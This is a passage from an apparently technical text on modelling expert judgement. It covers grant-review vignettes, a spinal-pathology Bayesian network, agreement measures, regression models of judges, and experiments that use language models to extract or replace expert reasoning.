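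The pilot exposed faults in the procedure. It produced more than 700 questions about probabilities, so the three clinicians had to divide them up, and the team dropped treatments from the model. The clinicians also found that depression could cause back pain, result from it, or be the main driver of a patient's condition.

### Predicting new verdicts

Reviewer 1's scores for new proposals are better evidence than her opinion of the graph, because they don't depend on what she believes about herself. The builders of PUFF, the lung-function program, ran this kind of test on 150 new cases.

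Even a good model will not predict Reviewer 1's scores perfectly, because she is not perfectly consistent. Under the invented probabilities, a prediction that she will give a high score to a proposal she finds both feasible and novel will be wrong one time in ten. For a feasible but familiar idea, no prediction can be right more than half the time. Having her re-score a few proposals shows the modeller how much error to expect.

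Good predictions can also come from a graph with the wrong arrows. Suppose another modeller draws T→F, T→S and N→S for Reviewer 1, so that track record affects the score directly and judged feasibility has no effect on it. With suitable probabilities, this graph gives the same four results as the table above. The funder's files show the team and the idea but not what the reviewer privately thought of the plan, so nobody could tell this graph from her own using past proposals, however many there were. A formula fitted to her past decisions would have the same limitation. But an auditor wants to know whether she rewards reputation directly, which she does only in the other modeller's graph.

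### Four versions of one proposal

To settle the disputed arrow T→S, the funder has to change the track record while keeping judged feasibility fixed. It can do this with vignettes, which are short written cases whose details the researcher controls. Suppose it takes a proposal to build a new sensor and writes four versions. The CVs show either that the team has built similar devices or that it has not, and an independent engineer's report finds either that the plan is likely to work or that it is unlikely to. Everything else is identical. The reviewers' mean scores, again invented, are:

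| | Low feasibility finding | High feasibility finding | Difference made by the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weak track record** | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| **Strong track record** | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| **Difference made by the record** | 1 | 1 | |

A strong track record adds one point whichever finding the reviewers read. If track record mattered only as evidence of feasibility, the two rows of scores would be the same. The difference supports a direct arrow from track record to score, provided several other assumptions hold.

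The difference has to be larger than chance would produce. A reviewer who saw two versions of the same proposal would notice the change, so each reviewer sees only one randomly chosen version of each proposal. A panel of three therefore needs many proposals. Suppose a reviewer scores 40 proposals, ten in each version, and her scores within a version have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The standard error of the difference made by the record is then 1.5 × √(1/20 + 1/20), or about 0.47. A one-point difference is only about twice that, barely enough to rule out chance.

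The reviewers also have to believe the engineer. Suppose that without an engineer's report, a strong record adds two points, entirely by making the plan look feasible. If reviewers only half trust the report and it removes half of this effect, a strong record will still add one point, so the same table can appear without any direct arrow. To check for this, the funder can ask some reviewers how feasible they find each version. If they rate the strong team's plan higher after reading the same finding, the report has not held feasibility fixed.

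Adding two versions with no engineer's report would help. If track record adds two points in those versions but only one when the engineer's finding is stated, then stating the finding removes one point of the effect. Track record may work partly by changing the expert's view of feasibility, or it may matter more when feasibility is uncertain. This design cannot distinguish between these explanations.

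Judged novelty must also stay fixed. The idea is the same in all four versions, but a reviewer might find it more original when it comes from a famous team. Track record would then add the extra point by raising judged novelty, which in turn raises the score.

Even if feasibility and novelty are fixed, the CVs may change other beliefs. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, gave 3,080 Americans a story about a country that was developing nuclear weapons. Some read that it was a democracy and others that it was not. In the simplest version of the story, those who read "democracy" were also more likely to think the country was rich, mostly Christian and an ally of the United States. The two groups' beliefs differed on all ten background features the researchers asked about. Encouraging people to think about the situation in the abstract did not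 reduce these differences. Adding details about trade and alliances brought the two groups' beliefs closer together on those subjects and related ones, but not on religion or wealth.

Reviewers could similarly take a strong CV as a sign of a well-equipped laboratory or, as Reviewer 2 argued in the joint session, of a team that can recover when things go wrong. Either belief could produce the extra point. The arrow T→S would still be correct in a graph that contains neither variable, but the funder could not conclude that its reviewers reward reputation for its own sake. To find out whether they do, it would also have to state the team's equipment or ability to recover.

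Dafoe and colleagues had more success with a story in which chance decided the important difference between versions. In one version an assassin killed the country's president and the army took over, and in the other the president survived and the country remained a democracy. Readers' beliefs about the country's background then differed much less between the versions. A funder could write that an earlier programme had drawn lots between equally rated teams, and that this team had either won the draw and completed a project or lost the draw. That would separate experience from the talent that usually goes with it, though it would test a narrower question than the original CVs did.

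The average may also hide differences between the reviewers. If Reviewer 2 added three points for a strong record and the others added none, the funder would see a mean effect of one point. Since each graph describes one reviewer, the funder should calculate the effect separately for each.

The record made a difference here, which supports T→S. If it had made no difference, that would have been weaker evidence against T→S, because the record might still matter when the engineer's finding is intermediate.

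In a related experiment, *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, Schmaling and Gallo (2024) had 605 experienced grant reviewers judge short summaries of proposals, partly to test whether the investigator's gender affected their judgements. *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* describes a study in which reviewers scored real applications to the US National Institutes of Health, including 400 from Black scientists, either in their original form or with the applicant's identity and institution hidden. Hiding all these details at once can show that some of them affect scores, but not which ones.

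### Testing a model of serious back conditions

After their pilot, Hill, Joyner and colleagues (2023) worked with outside clinicians to build the model described in *Assessing Serious Spinal Pathology Using Bayesian Network Decision Support*. The model was meant to help identify the few patients with low back pain who have a serious condition, such as cancer, an infection, a fracture or cauda equina syndrome (compression of the nerves at the base of the spine). The researchers recruited 16 clinicians, but eight missed the deadline for an online task and took no further part. The other eight attended the first workshop, and seven of them attended the second.

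The researchers had decided in advance that every variable must be a risk factor, a sign or symptom, or a "judgment factor", meaning a condition that might explain the patient's pain. The clinicians used a scale of 0 to 3 to rate the strength of each possible arrow from a risk factor to a judgment factor or from a judgment factor to a sign or symptom. The researchers kept the arrows with high ratings and little disagreement. The resulting network had 10 risk factors, 11 judgment factors and 17 signs and symptoms.

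Hill and colleagues used the term "judgment factor" instead of "diagnosis" because they thought it unrealistic to claim that the tool could make a diagnosis. But "judgment factor" could mean either a disease or a doctor's opinion. They explain that a history of cancer makes a diagnosis of cancer more likely, and that having cancer makes certain symptoms more likely, yet the network has one variable for both the diagnosis and the disease. The arrows from that variable to the symptoms make sense only if it represents the disease. The network is therefore a model of the subject matter, although they call it a model of clinical reasoning.

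The categories also did not allow for arrows from one judgment factor to another. For example, the network has separate variables for cancer, fractures and spinal cord compression, and both cancer and fractures can compress the cord. Hill and colleagues later questioned whether cord compression needed its own variable.

Pitchforth and Mengersen's framework lists seven kinds of validity. Hill and colleagues tested only four, because the other three required a comparable model, which they could not find. They compared their network with published guidance. Five spinal experts who had not helped to build it then checked whether its structure looked right and whether anything was missing or unnecessary. Finally, the researchers entered patient cases from the literature and from clinical practice, and compared the network's predictions with the known outcomes.

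The table gives results for the six conditions with predictions. Agreement between the five experts and the original clinicians is corrected for chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. For the predictions, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Condition | Agreement with outside experts | Prediction of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cauda equina syndrome | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Cancer or another growth | 1.00 | 0.96 |
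| Inflammatory condition | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Fracture | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Infection | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Nerve root condition | 0.93 | 0.59 |

The experts objected to the arrows for fractures, but they accepted almost all of those for infections and nerve root conditions, where the network predicted little better than guessing. Only asking experts whether the structure looked right would have missed two of the three weakest parts.

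The tests also helped explain the failures. The clinicians had linked fractures to bladder and bowel problems, unlike the published guidance, and had left out severe pain and a history of cancer, which the guidance included. Recordings of the workshops showed that they had distinguished fractures caused by injury from those caused by disease, but the graph did not include this distinction. For nerve root conditions, the network contained only one of the seven factors in the guidelines, because the clinicians had focused on more dangerous conditions when ranking the variables. Infections are hard to recognise because their symptoms resemble those of other conditions and their risk factors are rare.

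The researchers used only 19 basic cases, which they varied by adding symptoms. Two were of inflammatory conditions and one was of a nerve root condition, so the predictions for those conditions are especially uncertain. Sixteen came from the same 2020 publication that supplied the guidance on cauda equina syndrome, cancer, fracture and infection. The good results for cauda equina syndrome and cancer may partly reflect agreement between the clinicians and that publication about which symptoms matter.

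None of these tests checked how changing a cue would change a clinician's verdict. Hill and colleagues added a symptom to a case to see how the network responded. That is appropriate for a model of back conditions, but it shows little about how clinicians reach a verdict.

### Two measures of agreement

Modellers who compare verdicts need a measure that accounts for chance agreement. Suppose two reviewers each say yes or no to 100 proposals and agree on 90. How much better than chance that is depends on how often they say yes.

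| | Both yes | Both no | Disagree | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes is common | 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.80 |
| Yes is rare | 5 | 85 | 10 | 0.45 |

Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement with what chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The agreement score is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they disagree as often as chance would predict. Disagreeing on 10 per cent of answers is good when half of all the answers are yes, because two answers drawn at random would differ about 50 per cent of the time. It is much less impressive when only a tenth are yes, since random answers would then differ only about 18 per cent of the time.

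F1 measures how well one set of labels reproduces another that the researchers treat as correct. It combines precision, the share of flagged cases that deserved the flag, with recall, the share of deserving cases that received it:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose experts consider 20 sources unreliable. A program flags 25, including 18 of those 20. Its precision is 18/25 = 0.72, its recall is 18/20 = 0.90, and its F1 is 0.80.

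F1 does not correct for chance agreement. When there are several categories, researchers often calculate F1 for each and average the results, giving more weight to common categories. If 90 per cent of sources are reliable, a program that calls every source reliable gets a weighted average of 0.85. Its unweighted average is only 0.47, because its F1 for unreliable sources is zero.

### From interviews to an automated judge

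In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) used both measures in a project that turned expert judgement into written standards for a program that grades how AI systems answer questions about news and politics. They interviewed experts in different fields for several hundred hours, using methods adapted from cognitive task analysis. They showed the experts real AI responses and asked about the cues, comparisons and imagined changes behind their verdicts. A small group then turned the transcripts into draft standards.

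Other experts applied the standards independently. The researchers treated persistent disagreement as a sign that a definition was unclear or a scale was badly divided, and revised the definition or scale. They referred deeper disagreements to a larger group, which voted if it could not agree. Once the standards were final, the researchers adjusted only the automated judge, a program built around a language model, until it matched the experts' labels as closely as it could.

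For source quality, the judge assigns each cited source to one of six types, such as scholarly or journalistic, and decides whether a state controls the outlet. For neutrality, it follows a flowchart that depends on the kind of question. For example, if a user asks for an argument for one side, giving one counts as neutral and refusing does not. The judge then assesses the political lean of any answer that fails the neutrality test.

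The results below come from test cases the researchers had not used to adjust the judge: about 150 for source quality, 160 for neutrality and 100 for political lean.

| Verdict | Alpha between two experts (95% interval) | Judge's F1, weighted | Judge's F1, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 (0.76–0.89) | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| State-controlled or not | 0.69 (0.52–0.83) | 0.97 | 0.95 |
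| Neutral or not | 0.72 (0.60–0.83) | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Political lean | 0.65 (0.51–0.78) | 0.79 | 0.73 |

Goldfarb and colleagues aimed for an alpha of at least 0.67 and an F1 above 0.70. All the F1 scores meet the target, and the unweighted ones show that the judge did not succeed just by choosing the most common answer. Alpha for political lean is below the target. The whole interval for alpha is above 0.67 only for the type of source.

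Each alpha is based on labels from two experts, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. The intervals account for the choice of cases but not the choice of experts, so another pair might agree much less. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that a different panel might also have produced different labels for the judge to match.

Goldfarb and colleagues also compared their judge with two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, which devised their own ways of grading sources. On a chance-corrected measure of how well each identified the sources that experts considered problematic, the judge scored 0.79, Codex 0.30 and Claude Code 0.03. They conclude that the experts' reasoning made the difference. But the agents had neither the standards nor any labelled examples, and the experts' labels reflected definitions the agents had never seen. Giving one agent the standards and another only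 the labels would show which matters. The researchers plan experiments to separate the experts' contributions.

All five authors belong to Forum AI, which builds such judges and raised $3 million in its first round of funding, according to Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025). The company therefore has an interest in showing that the method works. It also keeps its test cases secret so that AI companies cannot train on them, which means outsiders cannot easily repeat the study. Even so, the study provides more evidence than the stopping rule in Forum AI's *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts*, which is to revise the criteria until experts recognise the results as what they would have concluded themselves.

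The product is a set of standards for how someone should grade a source, not a causal graph. High agreement shows that trained people can apply the standards consistently, but it doesn't show what influenced the experts' verdicts before they had the standards. For example, an expert might think less of an article because of its outlet's reputation, even if reputation isn't in the standards. To test this, the researchers would have to show experts the same article under different outlets' names.

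### When revision becomes fitting

Formative testing is meant to expose failures so that the modeller can revise the model, but the cases that prompted a revision can no longer serve as an independent test of it. Suppose the model of Reviewer 2 predicts a high score for a proposal that she marked down. The modeller notices that the applicant comes from a small university and adds an arrow for the university's size. The model now gets that proposal right, but university size may have no effect on her scores, and the new arrow may fit only that proposal. If he repairs every mistake this way, the model will eventually match all the test cases without predicting new ones any better, which statisticians call overfitting.

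A model can seem to improve by chance when successive versions are tested on the same verdicts, even if no single change looks suspicious. Suppose 20 versions, each no better than a coin toss, are tested on the same ten yes-or-no verdicts. If their successes are independent, the chance that at least one version gets eight or more right is about two in three. A modeller who keeps the best version will wrongly think the model has improved.

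The modeller can get an independent test by setting some cases aside at the start and not looking at them until the model is finished. If he then changes the model because it failed on one of these cases, that case no longer provides an independent test, and he needs new cases. He should also keep all versions of a proposal together, either set aside or used to build the model, because a model adjusted to fit the strong-team version would have an unfair advantage on the weak-team version.

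The urinary infection team repeatedly divided the same cases into a part for building the model and a part for testing it. This works when a computer fits the numbers from scratch each time, but not when a person who has already seen every case draws the arrows, because that person cannot forget the cases.

A small project can seldom set aside many cases for testing. If a model correctly predicts 12 of 15 held-out verdicts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 52 to 96 per cent. A test this small is enough to detect a useless model but not to choose between two reasonable ones. The modeller may do better to use the reviewers' time on vignettes that target the disputed arrow.

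If the modeller revises a standard whenever raters disagree, he will tend to end up with whatever is easiest to agree on, and these held-out test cases do not protect against that. Defining a strong track record as "more than 20 publications" would give an almost perfect alpha on both old and new proposals, but it would leave out whatever Reviewer 1 sees in a CV when she decides that the team can build the device. To detect this loss, the modeller has to compare the verdicts that follow from the standard with those Reviewer 1 gives without it.

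## Building the model without asking the expert

A researcher with a record of an expert's verdicts can try to infer the model from them, without asking the expert for reasons. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, traces the idea to Henry Wallace, later Vice-President of the United States, who suggested in 1923 using simple formulas to work out "what is on the corn judge's mind".

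### Policy capturing

Policy capturing means fitting a formula that predicts an expert's verdicts from the cues. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) describes the usual procedure. The researcher expresses each cue as a number, collects the expert's verdicts on many cases, and uses linear regression to find the weighted sum of the cues that best fits the verdicts. Psychologists call the weights the judge's policy.

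Suppose Reviewer 1 has scored 100 proposals from 1 to 10. For each proposal, an assistant records how many similar projects the team has completed and whether the application includes pilot results (1 if it does, 0 if not). The regression might give:

score = 3 + 0.4 × completed projects + 1.5 × pilot results

For a team with three completed projects and pilot results, the formula predicts a score of 3 + 1.2 + 1.5 = 5.7. The funder doesn't need to know which projects later succeeded, because the formula describes the reviewer's scores. Psychologists call such a formula "paramorphic", meaning that it predicts her scores without describing how she reaches them.

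### The lens model equation

If the researcher also knows how the cases turned out, a second regression can predict the outcomes from the same cues. The lens model equation combines the two regressions to explain how accurate the judge is:

r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Goldberg applied it to 29 clinical psychologists. Each had read 861 psychiatric patients' results on a personality questionnaire and rated how psychotic, rather than neurotic, each patient seemed. The cues were the questionnaire's 11 scores, and the outcome was the patient's actual diagnosis.

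| Term | Meaning | Average psychologist |
|---|---|---|
| r | Accuracy: the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the outcomes | 0.28 |
| Rₑ | Predictability: the correlation between the outcomes and the formula fitted to them | 0.46 |
| Rₛ | Consistency: the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the formula fitted to them | 0.77 |
| G | Matching: the correlation between the two formulas' predictions | 0.68 |
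| C | The correlation between the parts of the outcomes and verdicts that the formulas leave unexplained | 0.08 |

The first part of the equation gives 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77 = 0.24, and the second part adds about 0.05. The total is slightly above 0.28 because the terms are averages and don't multiply exactly.

The name "consistency" is a little misleading, because Rₛ doesn't fall only when a judge gives different verdicts on identical cases. It also falls when she uses a cue that nobody recorded or combines cues in a way that a weighted sum cannot represent. If these extra influences help her judge correctly, C is positive.

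A judge who followed her own formula perfectly would have an Rₛ of 1. The second part of the equation would then be zero, leaving an accuracy of G × Rₑ, or 0.31 for the average psychologist. The formula should therefore be more accurate than the judge it came from, unless she gains more accuracy from whatever the formula misses than she loses through inconsistency.

### Replacing the judge with the formula

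In Goldberg's study, 25 of the 29 formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. The improvements were small, at most 0.07, but most of them remained when Goldberg fitted the formulas to some patients and tested them on the others. Formulas fitted to only 86 patients were still more accurate than 72 per cent of the psychologists.

Averaging the 29 psychologists' ratings gave an accuracy of 0.35, which was better than the average formula. Fitting a formula to this average lowered the accuracy slightly, to 0.33, presumably because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. A funder that can have several reviewers read every proposal may gain more from averaging their scores than from replacing one reviewer with a formula.

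Later reviews broadly support Goldberg. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined results from 259 task settings, including many laboratory experiments. The judges' average accuracy was 0.55, and their formulas' was 0.64. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) covered only realistic tasks, from 35 studies, and also found that formulas generally did better. It found no clear evidence that the advantage depended on the field or on whether the judges were experts.

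However, the results vary a lot between tasks. Among the studies they list, formulas were 0.05 more accurate than 123 hospital doctors who assessed the circulation of patients in intensive care. But general practitioners deciding whether to prescribe an antidepressant were 0.05 more accurate than their formulas, and clinicians who estimated IQ from inkblot tests were more accurate by 0.14 and 0.17.

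A successful formula has not necessarily captured the expert's knowledge and removed her mistakes. Dawes tested this by comparing the judges' formulas with formulas whose weights he and a colleague had chosen at random. The random formulas kept only the direction of each cue, so a better test score, for example, always counted in a student's favour.

| What people predicted | Judges | Judges' formulas | Random weights | Equal weights |
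|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| First-year grades, predicted by students in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| First-year grades, predicted by students in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

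The random formulas did about as well on average as the judges' own formulas, and equal weights did better than either. A formula can therefore outperform a judge even if the only information it contains about her is which cues she used and in which direction.

The ellipses also show that accurate predictions reveal little about how cues combine. The experimenters set each ellipse's value by multiplying its size, shape and greyness in pairs and adding the products, yet a plain sum of the three correlated with the values at 0.97. If an expert used a similar rule, a regression could fit her verdicts almost perfectly while misrepresenting how she combined the cues.

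Dawes concluded that experts are good at choosing cues and bad at combining them. One of his examples is a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. Doctors coded features of each patient's biopsy and gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but the coded features did when a regression combined them.

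That regression used the patients' survival times. A formula fitted instead to the doctors' severity ratings did no better than the doctors, according to Kaufmann and Wittmann's figures. It modelled their judgement, so it kept their mistakes about which features mattered, and correcting those mistakes required information about the disease.

### Stated and fitted weights

Comparing the fitted weights with the weights an expert says she uses seems to directly test her self-knowledge. The two sets of weights matched at least roughly in the experiments by Morris and colleagues, and in most of the studies of experts that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed.

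A discrepancy is hard to interpret, because quite different weights can give similar scores. Dawes points out that if X and Y are uncorrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at 0.80. Suppose Reviewer 1 says that pilot results count twice as much as completed projects, and the regression gives the reverse weighting. The two formulas would put many proposals in a similar order, so it could take many verdicts to tell which one describes her judgement better.

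Dawes says that a regression may need 15 or 20 cases per cue before its weights predict new cases better than equal weights do. With six cues, that would be 90 to 120 proposals. A reviewer who reads 20 a year would need about five years to score that many, and her way of judging might change in the meantime. Goldberg's formulas could beat the psychologists after only 86 cases with 11 cues because even rough weights predict well, but rough weights are not accurate enough for someone who wants to know how much each cue matters to the expert.

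The two kinds of weight can also differ because they measure different things. Suppose every proposal in the funder's files includes pilot results because the application form requires them. The regression cannot estimate a weight for a cue that never varies. Reviewer 1 may still be right that pilot results matter a great deal to her, because she would reject any proposal without them.

### What past verdicts leave out

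The regression can only use cues that somebody has recorded. Karelaia and Hogarth compared tasks in which researchers gave judges the cues with tasks in which judges had to find or assess the cues themselves. The average value of C was 0.03 in the first kind of task and 0.13 in the second, which suggests that judges in the second were using information that the researchers had left out.

A missing cue can distort the other weights too. If experienced teams write clearer proposals and the data don't include clarity, the regression may attribute the effect of clear writing to the teams' completed projects. An interviewer might discover the missing cue, since Reviewer 1 might mention how hard a proposal was to read.

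The weights of correlated cues are hard to estimate separately, even when the files contain both cues. Suppose completed projects and the prestige of the team's university correlate at 0.9. Few proposals come from experienced teams at obscure universities or inexperienced teams at prestigious ones, and those are the proposals that show which cue matters. The uncertainty about each weight is 1/√(1 − 0.9²), or about 2.3, times what it would be if the cues were uncorrelated, so the funder would need about five times as many proposals to get the same precision. If the two cues always went together, no number of past proposals could separate their effects, but controlled vignettes could, because they can vary each cue independently.

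The scores also don't show the order in which Reviewer 2 works. If a reviewer who reads the CV first and one who reads it last give the same scores, the regression will produce the same formula for both. If Reviewer 2 stops reading at a fatal flaw, the regression will still include the novelty of ideas she never reached. A log of which pages she opened, and when, would help reconstruct her workflow, but it wouldn't show how much each page influenced her.

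Finally, the files leave out the opinions she forms along the way, so the regression cannot show whether completed projects raise her score by making the plan look feasible. Adding her own feasibility ratings would help only if she had not adjusted them to match the score.

### Decision steps from tutoring conversations

Regression needs numerical cues, whereas a language model can look for patterns in what experts write. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) compared the results of this approach with steps drawn from interviews.

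They used 700 excerpts from online maths lessons for children in the first five years of school. Each ended with a child's mistake, a novice tutor's reply, and the reply an expert would have given instead. The researchers who collected the excerpts had also used cognitive task analysis to interview four expert tutors. They used the interviews to develop three steps for replying to a mistake: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind the strategy. Each step came with a list of options.

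Cho and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write down the decisions that expert teachers make before they reply to a mistake. They did this in three ways:

- GPT-4o saw no conversations and relied on what it had learned in training.
- It saw 320 conversations, with both novice and expert replies, and could write as many steps as it liked.
- It saw the same conversations but had to write exactly three steps, like the interview-based version.

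They then tested each set of steps twice. In the machine test, GPT-4o used the steps to reply to 122 mistakes from other conversations and scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and how human they sounded. In the human test, 456 people with no experience of tutoring maths each replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored these replies for usefulness and caring, and the researchers calculated how far the scores fell short of those for the experts' replies.

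| Guidance | Machine replies: gain over no guidance | Number of novices | Novices' shortfall from experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99 | 0.84 |
| Steps from interviews | 0.47 | 87 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's steps, no conversations | 0.43 | 85 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's steps from conversations, limited to three | 0.62 | 94 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's steps from conversations, no limit | 0.72 | 91 | −0.09 |

The unrestricted steps from conversations did best in both tests. They beat the interview steps by 0.246 points for machine replies and 0.517 for novices, and both differences were statistically significant. With a limit of three steps, this advantage was no longer significant in either test. Cho and colleagues conclude that the language model had uncovered knowledge that the experts could not put into words.

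The individual scores make this conclusion doubtful. Among the novices, the steps from conversations raised the caring score by 0.818 points compared with the interview steps, but made no significant difference to usefulness. For machine replies, the gain in usefulness was 0.170, which was also not significant. Under GPT-4o's eight steps, tutors were to begin by acknowledging the student's effort and end with encouragement. In the interview-based version, encouragement was one option in a long list. About 60 per cent of the replies written with GPT-4o's steps opened with something like "Good try".

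Teachers can put caring into words. Cho and colleagues also tested two sets of general teaching tips from college websites, and neither scored significantly worse overall than the steps from conversations. The tips did at least as well on caring. The steps scored higher than the tips on usefulness, by 0.404 and 0.603 points, so they did contain something specific to maths tutoring. But their clearest advantage over the interviews was in caring, which a public web page could also supply.

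The comparison also relies on a single benchmark, drawn from interviews with four tutors. Its menus of options were probably harder for a novice to apply than direct instructions. Rewriting the interview steps as instructions, or asking the tutors how they keep a child motivated, might have closed much of the gap. The experiment shows only that one set of interview results made a worse guide than GPT-4o's list, not that experts cannot explain what they do.

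Scoring by a language model raises another problem. The experts' own replies scored only about 0.04 points higher than replies GPT-4o wrote with no guidance. If the scores barely separate an expert from an unguided model, a higher score is weak evidence that a model has learned what the expert knows.

Cho and colleagues checked the scoring with eight experienced tutors, who rated 40 replies. The tutors' rankings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness, which matters more for learning maths. Nobody measured whether children learned anything from the replies.

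The researchers repeated the machine test with other models. When Grok 4 Fast did the scoring, the main results were the same. When Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each repeated the whole procedure, their steps from conversations also beat the interview steps. But steps that these newer models wrote without any conversations did about as well, which suggests the models could already write high-scoring replies with little input from the experts. With Claude 3 Haiku, a weaker model from 2024, the interview steps beat all the steps the model wrote.

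A useful list of steps may not record what experts do. The researchers had asked for decisions made before the first reply, but GPT-4o's list includes checking that the student has understood the correction and praising their progress at the end. Those steps are part of a good lesson, but they come after the first reply. A modeller who turned the list into a workflow or causal graph would need to check it with the tutors.

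### Language models in place of experts

Some researchers skip both the interviews and the verdicts, and ask a language model to draw the graph. *Can LLMs Assist Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Causal Modeling?* (Shaposhnyk, Zahorska and Yanushkevich, 2025) applied this approach to a dataset of 400 people's sleep, health and habits. It used two language models, GPT-4o and a version of Claude, one to propose causal links and the other to check them. The second model confirmed 10 of the 12 links. Where the models gave links in both directions between two variables, such as stress and sleep duration, the researchers chose one direction themselves.

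They compared the result with a graph drawn by people and one produced by a statistical method, mainly by calculating each variable's entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability of each value the variable can take, and the sum is over all those values. Entropy is zero when one value is certain and highest when all values are equally likely. The language models' graph had the lowest average entropy, 1.42 against 1.48 for each of the others, which Shaposhnyk and colleagues took as a sign of clearer relationships between variables. The human graph, however, had the lowest median. Comparing against the human graph is also a weak test of the language models, because the paper describes the people who drew it as having "limited knowledge".

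Entropy cannot show whether the arrows are right. Suppose 50 of 100 people are stressed, 50 sleep too little, and 40 are in both groups. One graph has an arrow from stress to short sleep, another has the arrow reversed, and a third has no arrow. All three, when filled in from these data, give a probability of one half for stress and one half for short sleep. Each variable therefore has the same entropy in every graph, although the graphs represent contradictory causal claims. Average entropy also depends on which variables a graph contains, and the statistical method's graph included age while the language models' graph did not.

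Agreement between the two language models is weak support too. They were trained on largely similar text, so they may share mistakes. Both accepted a link from physical activity to sleep quality that the data did not support.

Researchers who model the dangers of AI face a shortage of experts, which makes substitutes for them attractive. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop where 22 specialists discussed the problem. They find it promising that some language models' risk estimates correlate highly with those of human experts, but regard accuracy as unproven. Groups of human experts disagree with each other on these risks, so matching one group is weak evidence of accuracy. Using language models to estimate the danger of systems like themselves is also circular. Jackson and colleagues add that a model whose results stay stable when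 its inputs change may be coherent and still misrepresent the real risk.

Agreement with people can be even more misleading in a model of a judgement. A language model trained on people's explanations might repeat the plausible but wrong reasons that both readers and observers gave in Nisbett and Bellows's study of job applicants.

The funder could ask a language model to draw a graph of how grant reviewers generally score proposals, without telling it anything about Reviewer 1. If her interview produces the same graph, she may be repeating common beliefs about reviewing. Arrows that appear only in her graph are more likely to come from her own experience, though they still need testing.

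### Combining interviews with verdicts

The choice of method depends on what records exist and what the model is for.

| Situation | Sensible starting point |
|---|---|
| Few past verdicts, or important cues missing from the files | Interviews |
| Many verdicts on similar cases, with the cues recorded | Policy capturing |
| The aim is only to make scoring more consistent | A formula, with equal weights if there are few cases |
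| The aim is to find out whether reputation affects the score directly | Interviews to find the possible paths, then controlled vignettes |
| The aim is to train novices, and experts have left many written replies | Steps drafted by a language model, which experts then correct |

A project with both an expert and her past verdicts can use each to check the other. The interviews should come first, because they supply the list of cues to record. If Reviewer 1 mentions clear writing, the funder can have somebody rate the clarity of each old proposal before running the regression.

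The interviewer can then use the regression to choose which cases to ask about. Suppose the formula predicts a 7 for a proposal she scored 4. The interviewer shows her the proposal, without mentioning the prediction, and asks what she makes of it. She may point out that the engineer who built the team's earlier devices has left. The funder can then record staff departures for all the proposals and check whether the new cue improves predictions for proposals that weren't used to find it, which would mean it helps explain more than this one score.

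The formula may also give a large weight to a factor that the expert says she ignores, such as the university's prestige. Reviewer 1 may be unaware of prestige's influence, or prestige may be correlated with something else that she does notice. The interviewer can ask what she sees in proposals from prestigious universities, and the funder can add those features to the regression. If prestige still has a large weight, the next step is to show her the same proposal under different universities' names.

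## What a small panel can and cannot show

Many of the projects described so far relied on panels of fewer than ten experts, and some on panels of three. Whether that is enough depends on what a funder wants to learn. A few experts can list many of the considerations that can affect a proposal's score, but they provide very little evidence of how many reviewers use each one. To check whether the scores pick out the best proposals, the funder needs to know how the proposed projects turned out, however many experts agree.

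### Finding considerations

Suppose that 20 per cent of all reviewers mark a proposal down if a key engineer has left the team. A panel misses this consideration only if none of its members is among the 20 per cent. If p is the share of experts who use a consideration and n is the size of the panel, then:

P(missed) = (1 − p)ⁿ

For a panel of three, this is 0.8³, or 51 per cent.

| Share of experts who use it | Missed by 3 experts | Missed by 6 | Missed by 11 |
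|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 20% | 51% | 26% | 9% |
| 10% | 73% | 53% | 31% |
| 5% | 86% | 74% | 57% |

The formula assumes that the funder draws the panel at random from the whole field, that everyone who uses the consideration mentions it, and that the interviewer writes it down. Experts leave out a lot, so the second assumption is usually false. If only half of the reviewers who care about departed engineers say so, the 10 per cent row applies instead of the 20 per cent row, and a panel of six is more likely than not to miss the consideration.

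Better questions can therefore substitute for extra experts. The airway surgeons named 44 per cent of the listed steps without help and 66 per cent with prompting. If surgeons forget steps independently of one another, two unprompted surgeons would together name about 69 per cent, so prompting added roughly as many steps as a second surgeon would have.

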